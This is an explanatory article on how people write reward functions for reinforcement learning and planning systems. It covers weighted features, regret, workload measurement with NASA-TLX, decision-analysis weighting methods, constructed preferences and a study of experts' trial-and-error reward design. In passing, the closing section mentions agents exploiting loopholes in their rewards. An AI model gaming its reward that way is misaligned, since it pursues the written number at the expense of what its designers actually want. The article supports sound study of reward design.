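# How people specify reward functions, and how hard it is for them

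## What does a person have to do to specify a reward, and how is the effort measured?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome of a system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing what follows, the system searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Planning software for robots does much the same, using a model of the world instead of trial and error. In both cases, a person usually writes the reward function.

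The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that gives an immediate number for taking an action in a state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One run of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. Its return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

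$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives three steps later than another counts for 0.729 as much.

Because every trajectory has a return, a reward function ranks all possible behaviour, including behaviour its author never thought about. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. These returns rank driving above parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, a risk that the person who chose them probably accepted without noticing.

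In many studies of how people write rewards, the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as time taken or distance to a person, and a weight is the number that multiplies it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) writes the reward of a trajectory ξ as $r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The weights determine how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another.

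### A delivery robot with two routes

Take a robot that carries parcels through an office building. Route A takes 10 minutes and brings the robot close to people twice. Route B takes 14 minutes and avoids people altogether. The designer charges 1 point per minute and w points per close pass, so the rewards are:

- Route A: −10 − 2w
- Route B: −14

Route B is the better choice when 10 + 2w is greater than 14, which means w is greater than 2. Because each minute is penalized one point, w is measured in minutes. Setting w = 3 means that one close pass is as bad as three extra minutes. Doubling both weights would not change the choice, since only their ratio matters.

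A designer who sets the weight with a slider sees the robot take route B at w = 2.1 and at w = 50, so watching it in this building can show only that the weight is above 2. Widely different weights can also produce similar results in less artificial problems. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which studied simulated arm movements, found that varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference when the reward had no term for physical effort. With an effort term, the balance between the weights mattered, and too large an effort weight made the simulated user fail the task.

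Slack makes the designer's task easier in one environment but can lead to the wrong behavior in another. Suppose the designer, on reflection, would accept up to three extra minutes to avoid one close pass, so the right weight is 3, but writes 5. In the first building this does no harm, because the robot takes route B either way. In a second building the short route takes 10 minutes with one close pass, and the detour takes 14 minutes with none, so the detour scores higher only if w exceeds 4. With w = 5 the robot takes the detour, but with the right weight it would take the short route, which scores −13 against −14 for the detour.

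The one point lost is the regret, which is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the chosen behaviour. Regret can also arise in the first building. If the designer had written w = 1, the robot there would take route A. Under the right weight, route A is worth −16 and route B is worth −14, so the regret would be 2.

### The design problem and its steps

In this example, the weight is 3 in the true reward, the function that would express exactly what the person wants, and 5 in the proxy reward, the function the person actually writes. The true reward for the toy building has one unknown number. A real office adds noise, lifts, wet floors, someone on crutches, and an open-ended list of other factors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly.

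The formal version of the problem began with *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which was motivated by an interest in evolution. Its setup has a learning agent, a probability distribution over environments, a set of candidate reward functions, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the candidate that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

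The best reward function for an agent need not be the fitness function itself. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Thirst affects fitness only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best purely hunger-based reward also penalised thirst. Performance peaked in a narrow region, at a thirst penalty of 0.04. Rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the agent from getting thirsty but led to low fitness. So even when the goal is known and very simple, a good reward for a limited learner may contain terms that the goal lacks, with weights that are hard to guess.

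Later writers call this the reward design problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restate it for a human designer. The designer has a true reward in mind, a model of the world in which the system will run, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and some expectation of how the system will behave under each of them. The task is to choose a proxy under which the resulting behaviour scores well by the true reward. Singh and colleagues put the limitation in the agent, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it in the designer, who can make mistakes. (Whether the system should then take the proxy at its word or treat it as evidence is a separate question.)

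In practice the work has four steps, and they go round in a loop:

1. Choose the features.
2. Set the weights.
3. Predict the resulting behaviour, or run the system and watch.
4. Revise, and go back to whichever step seems to be at fault.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the loop with a flight-shopping assistant. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She starts with a weight of −1 on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a weight of −5 on layovers, and the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She thinks she is done, but the assistant never picked a bad overnight flight while she was watching, so she didn't think to add a weight for overnight flights. On the next set of flights, the assistant buys one. Her weights on price and layovers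 were right, but she had made an error in step 1 that steps 3 and 4 gave her no chance to catch.

Predicting the behaviour that a reward will produce is easy for two of the ways to specify one and hard for almost all the others. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the designer of a controller for a hydroelectric reservoir, who must balance power output against floods and unmet demand for irrigation. Doubling the weight on power will not generally double the power output, because outcomes do not change in proportion to weights. Hayes and colleagues call the procedure "semi-blind" because the designer tries some weights, stops at the first acceptable result, and never learns what the untried weights would have given. They also object that the designer has to guess the preferences of the people who ought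 to decide, in this case perhaps a government.

Revising a reward is difficult when it must work in several environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) point out in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment can break it in another. The designer then goes back and forth between environments, and even experts make mistakes in this process.

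### Measuring the effort

The simplest measure of effort is time. Ratner and colleagues, for instance, timed people as they tuned a reward with sliders. Time is objective, but it includes the machine's work as well as the person's. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants compared pairs of robot trajectories, and several complained about the wait because the software needed about 45 seconds to produce each question. A faster computer would have shortened the wait without changing what the participants had to do.

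Researchers can also measure effort by counting revisions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 reinforcement learning practitioners tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Six of them saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's ranking. They changed their weights 44 times on average, while the five who didn't see the score changed theirs 50 times. All 11 had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, so the counts suggest that eight weights are a lot to tune. But counting revisions doesn't distinguish a careless change from one made after ten minutes' thought.

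Some studies also measure effort with ease-of-use scales, on which participants rate how much they agree with a set of statements. Ratner and colleagues used six statements, including that the process was frustrating and that the participant "went back and forth between different slider values a lot". *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) includes a statement that teaching the robot takes little mental effort. These statements are quick to rate, but they differ between studies, which makes the results hard to compare.

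The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the nearest thing to a common standard for measuring this effort. Hart and Staveland developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, originally for pilots in automated aircraft. After a task, the person rates it on six scales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The wording in the table below follows *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025; HCI is human–computer interaction). The ratings, and the importance weights in the last column, are for an imaginary designer who has just spent an hour on reward weights.

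| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much mental and perceptual activity the task took | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 30 | 1 |
| Performance | How successful the person feels (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work for that result | 60 | 4 |
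| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 60 | 3 |

The raw score is the plain average, (70 + 10 + 30 + 40 + 60 + 60) / 6 = 45. In the original procedure, the person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's importance weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. With the weights in the table, the score is (350 + 0 + 30 + 80 + 240 + 180) / 15, or about 59, which is about 14 points higher than the raw score from the same ratings.

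Real people's answers can also produce a gap of that size. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) gave the full procedure to seven people and got a raw average of 52 and a weighted average of 65 from the same answers. Seven people is a very small sample, and the broader evidence on which version works better is mixed. Hart's own review covered 29 studies that compared the two. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she concluded that researchers could use either. That is fine as long as they report which one they used, but many don't. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and only 16 stated the version. Fourteen had altered the scales.

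Scale ranges cause the same confusion. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) gives workload scores of 9.66 and 11.87 on a 21-point scale for two ways of steering a group of robots. Both scores would be very low on a scale to 100. But 9.66 corresponds to 48 out of 100 if the 21 points run from 0 to 20, or 43 if they run from 1 to 21.

More fundamentally, it is unclear what NASA-TLX measures. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, and *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* describes a heated dispute over whether workload is a credible scientific construct or a folk notion. Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people did an unfamiliar text-entry task at one of two levels of difficulty. They found little evidence that NASA-TLX detected the differences that mattered,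 or that it agreed with a rival questionnaire. Another weakness is that people fill in the index only after the task, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes, so a single number has to represent the whole task even if, for example, fifty minutes were dull and ten were very unpleasant.

For reading studies of reward design, what matters most about the NASA Task Load Index is whether equal steps in score correspond to equal steps in workload. Babaei and colleagues report evidence that they do not, because ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than a score of 60. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) uses measurement theory to criticize the index. Yet Muslimani and colleagues describe the benefit of their alignment score for Lunar Lander as a 30% drop in workload, and their paper from the year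 before puts the benefit of the same score at a factor of 1.5. It seems safer to take both figures as evidence of the direction of the effect, but not its size.

The performance scale is also a problem. Unlike the other scales, it runs from good to poor, which makes mistakes easy. It also counts a person's belief in their own success as part of the workload score. In the Lunar Lander study, participants with the alignment score felt more successful, as expected, since they had a live readout of how well they were doing. One sixth of their raw workload score therefore reflects reassurance as much as work. They also reported less effort and frustration, so this doesn't explain the whole difference, but it is a reason to look at the separate scales as well as the total.

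The index can still be useful within a single study, where both groups fill in the same form, but scores from different papers can't be compared as if they were on a common scale.

### Effort beside results

A designer can always reduce the effort by doing a worse job. The person with the delivery robot could leave w at 1, finish in two seconds and rate the experience highly, but the robot would then go past people all day. Studies that measure effort should therefore measure quality too. The usual measures of quality are regret, when the researchers know the true reward, and task success, when they can at least tell whether the system did what it was meant to do.

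A method can produce better results without being easier to use. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, people trained a robot either with demonstrations alone or with demonstrations plus comparisons of trajectories. They rated the robot from the combined method as clearly better at the task, and they preferred that method, but there was no evidence that they found it easier. In the Lunar Lander study, the two groups had similar revision counts (44 and 50), but landers trained on the final weights reached the pad in 63% of runs with the alignment score and 20% without it. Those percentages are rough because one group had six people and the other had five (the standard errors are 18 and 20 points), though the difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

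The measured quality of a reward also depends on the environments in which researchers test it. Ratner and colleagues computed regret on 100 random environments that the participants had never seen. In the office building example, a weight of 5 looks perfect if it is tested only in the building where the designer tuned it.

### Assigned targets and a person's own preferences

Researchers need the true reward to compute regret, but they don't have it if it is in the participant's head, so they commonly assign one. Ratner and colleagues chose a reward, showed participants the trajectory it produces, and asked them to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour. They explain that they did this instead of using people's internal preferences because they needed a reward to score against. *CRED* (2026), a study of preference queries, assigned the reward through instructions. Participants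 were told, for example, that a robot could cross grass but that such routes might use more energy. These instructions reflected a fixed list of weights, including −2 for distance on grass and −0.1 for distance on paving. In the Lunar Lander study, participants worked from a domain expert's preferences instead of their own. The expert had marked the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs.

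These studies measure how people work from somebody else's preferences, which is defensible because people also do this in practice. In industry, the person who writes the reward is often not the person who knows what good behaviour looks like, and Muslimani and colleagues describe reward design as a collaboration between a practitioner and a domain expert.

Specifying an assigned preference is a different task from working out one's own. A participant told to "make the robot take route B" can push the slider up until the robot turns. The question "How many minutes is it worth to keep the robot away from your colleagues?" has no such stopping point. The person has to decide on an answer, and may not have had one before being asked. Some studies do let people use their own preferences, but they then have no assigned target to check the results against. In the 2024 study of assistive robots,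 participants ranked trajectories by their own preferences, and the evaluation compared how they perceived the different methods.

Studies that assign people a target usually assign the features too. Muslimani and colleagues state that they assume the eight Lunar Lander features suffice for the goal, so their participants could not have made Alice's mistake with the overnight flights. The participants did not have to do the first step of the loop or decide what a good landing was. An expert, one of the paper's authors, had already decided that by going through all 148 pairs by hand. The workload scores cover only the eleven people who came afterwards, so they leave out the expert's work.

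## Can people say in numbers how much one aim matters against another?

People can roughly say in numbers how much one aim matters against another, but the numbers depend heavily on how they are asked. There is a lot of evidence on this from decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options when several aims compete. Decision analysts have asked people questions like "How many minutes is it worth?" since the 1970s, though mostly about jobs, flats and power stations. Their standard model is a weighted sum of scores, which has the same form as a linear reward function, and they use the word "attributes" for what reward designers call features.

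### Importance and exchange rates

A designer might say that for an office robot, keeping away from people matters about three times as much as speed. That ratio doesn't mean anything until someone specifies how much time is being compared with how many close passes. In the delivery example, w = 3 meant that one close pass is as bad as three extra minutes. If an engineer starts logging time in seconds, the time weight has to fall from 1 to 1/60, because a second is a sixtieth as bad as a minute. If the weights stay at 1 and 3, a close pass is only as bad as three extra seconds, and the robot will squeeze past someone to save four seconds.

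The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between aims. According to *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, weights have to be proportional to the relative value of a unit change in each aim, or they won't reflect the trade-offs people are willing to make.

The range of the options causes a similar problem. Decision analysts usually rescale each feature so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight then measures the value of moving from worst to best, a change they call a swing. In the first building, times run from 10 to 14 minutes and close passes from 0 to 2. If one close pass counts as much as three minutes, the swing in time is worth 4 minutes and the swing in passes is worth 6, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

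Now somebody adds a third route that takes 22 minutes. The time swing grows from 4 minutes to 12, so the correct weights become 0.67 for time and 0.33 for passes, although the designer's values have not changed. If the designer leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, each minute counts for 0.4/12 and each pass for 0.6/2. One pass is then as bad as nine minutes, so the robot would take an eight-minute detour to avoid one colleague.

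A reward function in raw units avoids the range problem, since a penalty per minute stays correct whichever routes are available. But designers often rescale features to a common scale, and then the weights depend on each feature's original range again.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is direct rating, in which the person gives each feature a number or divides 100 points among the features. It is quick, but people can easily rate how important a feature is without thinking of any particular amount of it.

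Swing weighting brings the amounts in. For the first building it goes like this:

1. The designer imagines the worst case on every feature, a 14-minute trip with two close passes.
2. The designer picks the feature to improve first, from worst to best, and gives that swing 100 points. Here it is the passes.
3. The designer gives the other swing fewer points, in proportion to its value. Going from 14 minutes to 10 gets 67.
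4. The analyst divides by the total, which gives 0.6 and 0.4.

The analyst turns these into reward weights by dividing each by the size of its swing. That gives 0.3 per pass and 0.1 per minute, so the exchange rate is again three minutes per pass.

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares two criteria at a time and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the designer also cares about energy use and says that close passes are 2 times as important as time, time is 3 times as important as energy, and close passes are 4 times as important as energy. The analyst puts these answers in a matrix, with their reciprocals below the diagonal.

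| | Close passes | Time | Energy | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close passes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Time | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Energy | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to sum to 1. With three criteria, one can compute them by multiplying the three numbers in each row, taking the cube root (2.00, 1.14 and 0.44), and dividing each root by the sum of the roots. The designer's answers are slightly inconsistent, because 2 × 3 implies that close passes are 6 times as important as energy, but the designer said 4. In the final weights, the ratio is about 4.6. Analysts normally ask for new ratings if a standard inconsistency score exceeds 0.1, and here it is about 0.02. Even consistent ratings aren't exchange rates, because "twice as important as time" doesn't specify how many passes are being compared with how many minutes.

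An indifference question asks for the exchange rate directly. The designer compares a 10-minute route that has one close pass with a route that has none, and adjusts the second route's time until the two seem equally good. If the designer stops at 13 minutes, one close pass is as bad as three extra minutes, so w is 3. For n features, n − 1 such answers are enough to work out all the weights. The analyst also has to know whether the tenth extra minute is as bad as the first.

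A lottery question uses an adjustable probability instead. Suppose the designer must choose between a certain 13-minute route with no close passes and a gamble on a 10-minute route that has either no close passes or two. If the designer is indifferent when the chance of two passes is 50%, then three extra minutes are as bad as an average of one close pass, so w is again 3.

Finally, instead of stating a number, the designer can choose between options while a program narrows down the weight. Suppose w is between 0 and 16 minutes. The first question is whether the designer would accept an 8-minute detour to avoid one close pass. If not, w is below 8 minutes, and the next question is about a 4-minute detour. Each answer halves the interval, so four answers locate w within one minute and six locate it within 15 seconds. Locating a trade-off within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes seven answers,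 since 2⁷ = 128.

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use this kind of search to find out how someone wants to judge a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The person compares pairs of classifiers while the algorithm searches for the weights on the different kinds of error, then for the weights on gaps between groups of people, and finally for the trade-off between overall errors and those gaps. For q weights and a tolerance of ε, the number of questions grows in proportion to q log(1/ε), so it rises slowly with added precision but in direct proportion to the number of weights. A classifier with three categories can make six kinds of error. At seven halvings per weight, one pass over the error weights takes about 6 × 7 = 42 comparisons, even if each halving needs only one. With two groups of people, the fairness weights take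 two more searches of the same size, which brings the total to well over a hundred comparisons.

The paper's guarantees apply to an "oracle" that answers according to a fixed hidden metric, possibly with some noise, but a person may not have a fixed metric. Also, in a plain binary search, one early wrong answer discards the half of the interval that contains the right weight.

### How good are the answers?

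If people gave exchange rates, their rescaled weights would change with the range of the options, as in the example with the 22-minute route. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested this in two experiments. Direct importance ratings did not change with the range, while swing weights and weights from indifference questions changed, but less than they should have.

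*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports the results of such studies on an index where 1 means people fully adjusted their weights to the range and 0 means they didn't adjust them at all. In Fischer's results, direct ratings score 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and indifference questions between 0.63 and 0.78. The average was 0.34 in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (Von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993). *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that the analytic hierarchy process and direct ratings were both significantly less sensitive to the range than swing weights or indifference questions.

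Monat uses a choice between three cars to show what can go wrong. The buyer weights price at 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style at 0.1 each. The Cavalier costs $15,900 and the Accord $16,100, and the Accord is better on everything else. Rescaling stretches the $200 difference across the full range from 0 to 10. With the buyer's weights, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the Accord 3.0. If the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the small price range, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But with an adjustment of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

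Monat designed the example to fail, and he acknowledges that poor adjustment often leaves the final choice unchanged. Stewart and Ely, in a 1984 study that Monat describes, suggested that people's weights express general attitudes towards the criteria rather than specific trade-offs. Someone who says that price matters most may be thinking of the ordinary range of car prices, and would then have no reason to change that opinion when one more car is added to the list.

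Researchers disagree about the remedy. Weber and Borcherding (1993) surveyed the evidence in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and, by Monat's account, concluded that analysts should stop using methods based on importance. Monat would keep the importance judgments but change the scales, so that each runs from the worst to the best value the person can imagine. For someone writing a reward function, both proposals mean settling the amounts being compared before asking for the number.

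The method of asking also changes the weights. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 people, most of them students, compared three jobs they were interested in. They chose two to five criteria themselves and weighted them with five methods in random order. The most important criterion got on average 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the next one with direct rating, swing weighting and indifference questions, but almost 4 times with the usual 1-to-9 scale of the analytic hierarchy process.

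Much of that gap comes from the scale. Some participants used a version in which "strongly more important" stood for 2.33 instead of 5. They used the verbal labels about as often as the other participants did, so their ratios were lower, between 2.2 and 2.4. People seem to have chosen the words and ignored the numbers behind them. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may use the numbers just to rank the criteria.

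This habit would also explain why splitting a feature can change its weight. A designer who gives close passes 100 points and time 80 has put 44% of the weight on time. Suppose an engineer then splits time into driving time and waiting time, and the designer gives close passes 100 points and the two new features 80 and 50. Time now has 130 points out of 230, or 57%, although it matters no more than before. The percentages are only an illustration, but Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen use the sequence 100, 80, 50 to describe how people answer. The effect matters in reward design because somebody always has to decide whether "comfort" is one feature or four.

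Even indifference questions, which do best on range, can be biased. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, gave 336 people a choice of apartments with three attributes. An analyst can build all the questions around either the most important attribute or the least important one, and in theory the choice should make no difference. They expected questions built around the most important attribute to raise the weights of the most and least important attributes at the expense of the middle one, and questions built around the least important attribute to do the opposite. They found that this anchoring effect was significant, and that a procedure using both attributes as references reduced it. Because nobody knows the participants' true weights, the experiment shows that the answers became more coherent, but not that they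 became more accurate.

The differences in weights affect the final choice less than their size suggests. In the job study, all five methods picked the same best job for 69% of participants and produced the same complete ranking for 56%. Still, there were only three jobs to rank, and for almost a third of participants the best job depended on the method. Participants were about equally satisfied with the scores from every method, so they couldn't have noticed this from how the results felt. A robot planner chooses among far more than three trajectories, so a small error in the weights is much more likely to change its behaviour.

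### Do people have the preferences before someone asks?

Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while they answer. If so, the biases above may not be errors in measuring a true weight, because the person may not have had one before being asked. His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the other.

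Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. One bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Economists who suspected the experiment was flawed repeated it with stronger incentives and tighter controls, and also found reversals.

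Slovic explains the reversals by proposing that people give extra weight to information in the same form as the answer. Prices are in money, so people give more weight to the size of a cash prize when they set prices. When he and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with things like dinners and cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. If the same thing happens with robots, a designer who has to answer in minutes will give time more weight than a designer who chooses between two routes, and so will accept fewer extra minutes to avoid a close pass.

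Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to where they started, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A designer who settles on w = 3 while tuning may not agree with it a few days later.

Decision analysts reply that careful procedure still produces usable weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, accept that the biases are a real risk but argue that analysts who know about them can reduce them. They also point out that the literature has no reports of these biases in practical applications, though this may only mean that nobody was checking. Ishizaka and Siraj, in *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, tested three weighting tools in an experiment with incentives and found that inconsistent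 judgments did not affect how useful the tools were. Slovic himself describes market experiments in which preference reversals finally disappeared after repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Those market experiments fit both views, since penalties might help people discover what they wanted all along or might teach them to answer consistently. The difference may matter less for designing a reward function than for theory. An exchange rate that the designer has thought about, checked with a second method and still accepts a week later is reasonable to give a robot, even if the designer only formed it while answering. A number from a single question is much weaker evidence of what the person wants.

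### Weighing fairness against profit

The people who decide how an automated system should treat the public may have to weigh quantities they have never heard of. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, give the example of a hypothetical bank that uses a classifier to approve loans. The classifier tends to disadvantage applicants under 26. A policy maker has to weigh the average profit per applicant, the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants, and the gap in error rates between them. Both gaps are measures of fairness, but closing one may widen the other.

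Zhang and colleagues use the analytic hierarchy process but include amounts in the questions, so the policy maker compares $100 of profit per applicant with a change of 0.1 in one of the gaps. Someone who rates profit and the approval gap as equally important, and each as twice as important as the error gap, gets weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The weights also depend on the amounts. If the questions had used $50 and the policy maker had given the same answers, each dollar would have counted twice as much.

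Weights and outcomes are also only loosely connected in these results. With almost all the weight on profit, the bank earns $130 per applicant, the approval gap is 0.06 and the error gap is 0.11. With the balanced weights, the bank earns $110 and the approval gap almost disappears. But the error gap grows to 0.14, even though the policy maker more than doubled its weight, from 0.09 to 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested the method with users. They expected people to have trouble understanding the two fairness measures and rating them as ratios, so their interface replaces the technical names with descriptions in terms of loans. They also suggest asking policy makers to choose between complete outcomes, which would take more questions but would probably give more reliable weights. Policy makers would still need to understand the measures, because each outcome would consist of a profit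 and two gaps.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A person who can't give an exact figure, such as three minutes, may still be able to give a range, such as two and a half to three and a half minutes. That range is enough for the delivery robot, because its choice changes at w = 2 in the first building and at w = 4 in the second, both outside the range. A more precise answer would help only in a building where the choice changes at a value inside the range.

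*Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into planning software. Each aim's weight is given as an interval, and because the weights must sum to 1, one interval can narrow another. With two aims, if one weight lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and the other between 0.5 and 0.9, the first can't be higher than 0.5. The planner then works out a set of permitted actions for each situation instead of a single one. A rescue robot that finds a road blocked can take another permitted road and still respect the person's preferences. In an online study with 100 participants, people found these sets of actions more informative and satisfying than single plans. They also preferred plans based on human preferences to arbitrary plans, though this is a weak test.

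Ranges can be useful even when they are wide. In 2012, people found marbled crayfish, an invasive species that reproduces by cloning, in a Swedish waterway. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) analysed six possible responses, from doing nothing to poisoning the water. They asked an expert with over 30 years' experience of crayfish management to weigh harm to other wildlife, how long the harm would last, feasibility and cost. Ordinary swing weighting begins from a case in which everything is at its worst. The researchers considered that case too unnatural to judge, so they used lottery questions about smaller changes.

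The expert could give a range instead of an exact point of indifference. In one question, the expert preferred a guaranteed outcome with more harm to wildlife over a gamble with a 60% chance of the least feasible outcome, but preferred the gamble when that chance was 35%. The expert gave no preference for chances in between. In terms of weights, one step on the four-point scale for wildlife harm is worth between 0.7 and 1.2 steps on the scale for feasibility.

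The probabilities were even vaguer, with the prior chance that any crayfish were still there ranging from 10% to 90%. Yet Sahlin and colleagues could rule out three of the six responses: the biocide, raising the pH, and draining and dredging. The remaining three were doing nothing, fishing the crayfish out, and draining the water and removing them by hand. To choose among those, the managers would have needed narrower ranges or a rule for deciding under uncertain weights. The expert also found the questions conceptually difficult, even with an explanation of lotteries on the screen, and Sahlin and colleagues recommend having a facilitator present.

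Some people may not be able to give even a range. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient who would find it very difficult to state in advance every acceptable trade-off between the chance of a cure and the side effects. They recommend computing the treatments that could be best under some set of preferences and letting the patient choose from those. The patient then doesn't have to state any weights, but this method needs a person to make each choice, which is difficult to arrange for a robot that makes thousands a day.

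## Why do experts write rewards that ask for the wrong thing?

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that many specialists in reinforcement learning write rewards that are maximised by behaviour they don't want, even in a very small problem. They do this even though they know how a learner will use the numbers they write.

One study began with a survey of 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, who had all designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from intuition, 15 from a reward somebody else had written, and only ten from a performance objective for the task (they could choose several answers). Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and two by scoring example trajectories.

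Thirteen practitioners had changed the reward because learning had stalled, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Those 13 were using the reward both to state the goal and to help the agent reach it, and an edit that helps with one can undermine the other. Shi and Knox (2026) write in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that experts still commonly design rewards by trial and error, though they cite this study and an earlier one rather than new data.

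### A grid world with four numbers

Booth and colleagues watched experts write rewards for Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues. As before, a thirsty agent can't eat, and the goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible. The food and water are in two random corners, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating keeps the agent fed for one step. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each later step.

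The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each state of the agent's body, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the goal exactly, giving one point for every step on which the agent is fed.

Thirty people took part in one-hour sessions, talking aloud as they chose the four numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings. Seventeen were PhD students, but seven were advanced undergraduates, and passing an in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify as an expert. After each training run, participants could see how often the agent had been fed, how much reward it had collected and where it had spent its time. They had to train at least three agents before submitting their best attempt.

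Booth and colleagues then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward. They called the reward valid for a layout if this behaviour kept the agent fed as often as the best behaviour under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Poor learning can't cause a failure in this test, because the computed behaviour is near-optimal for whatever reward the participant wrote. However, the test used each participant's own discount factor, so some failures may come from that choice instead of the four numbers.

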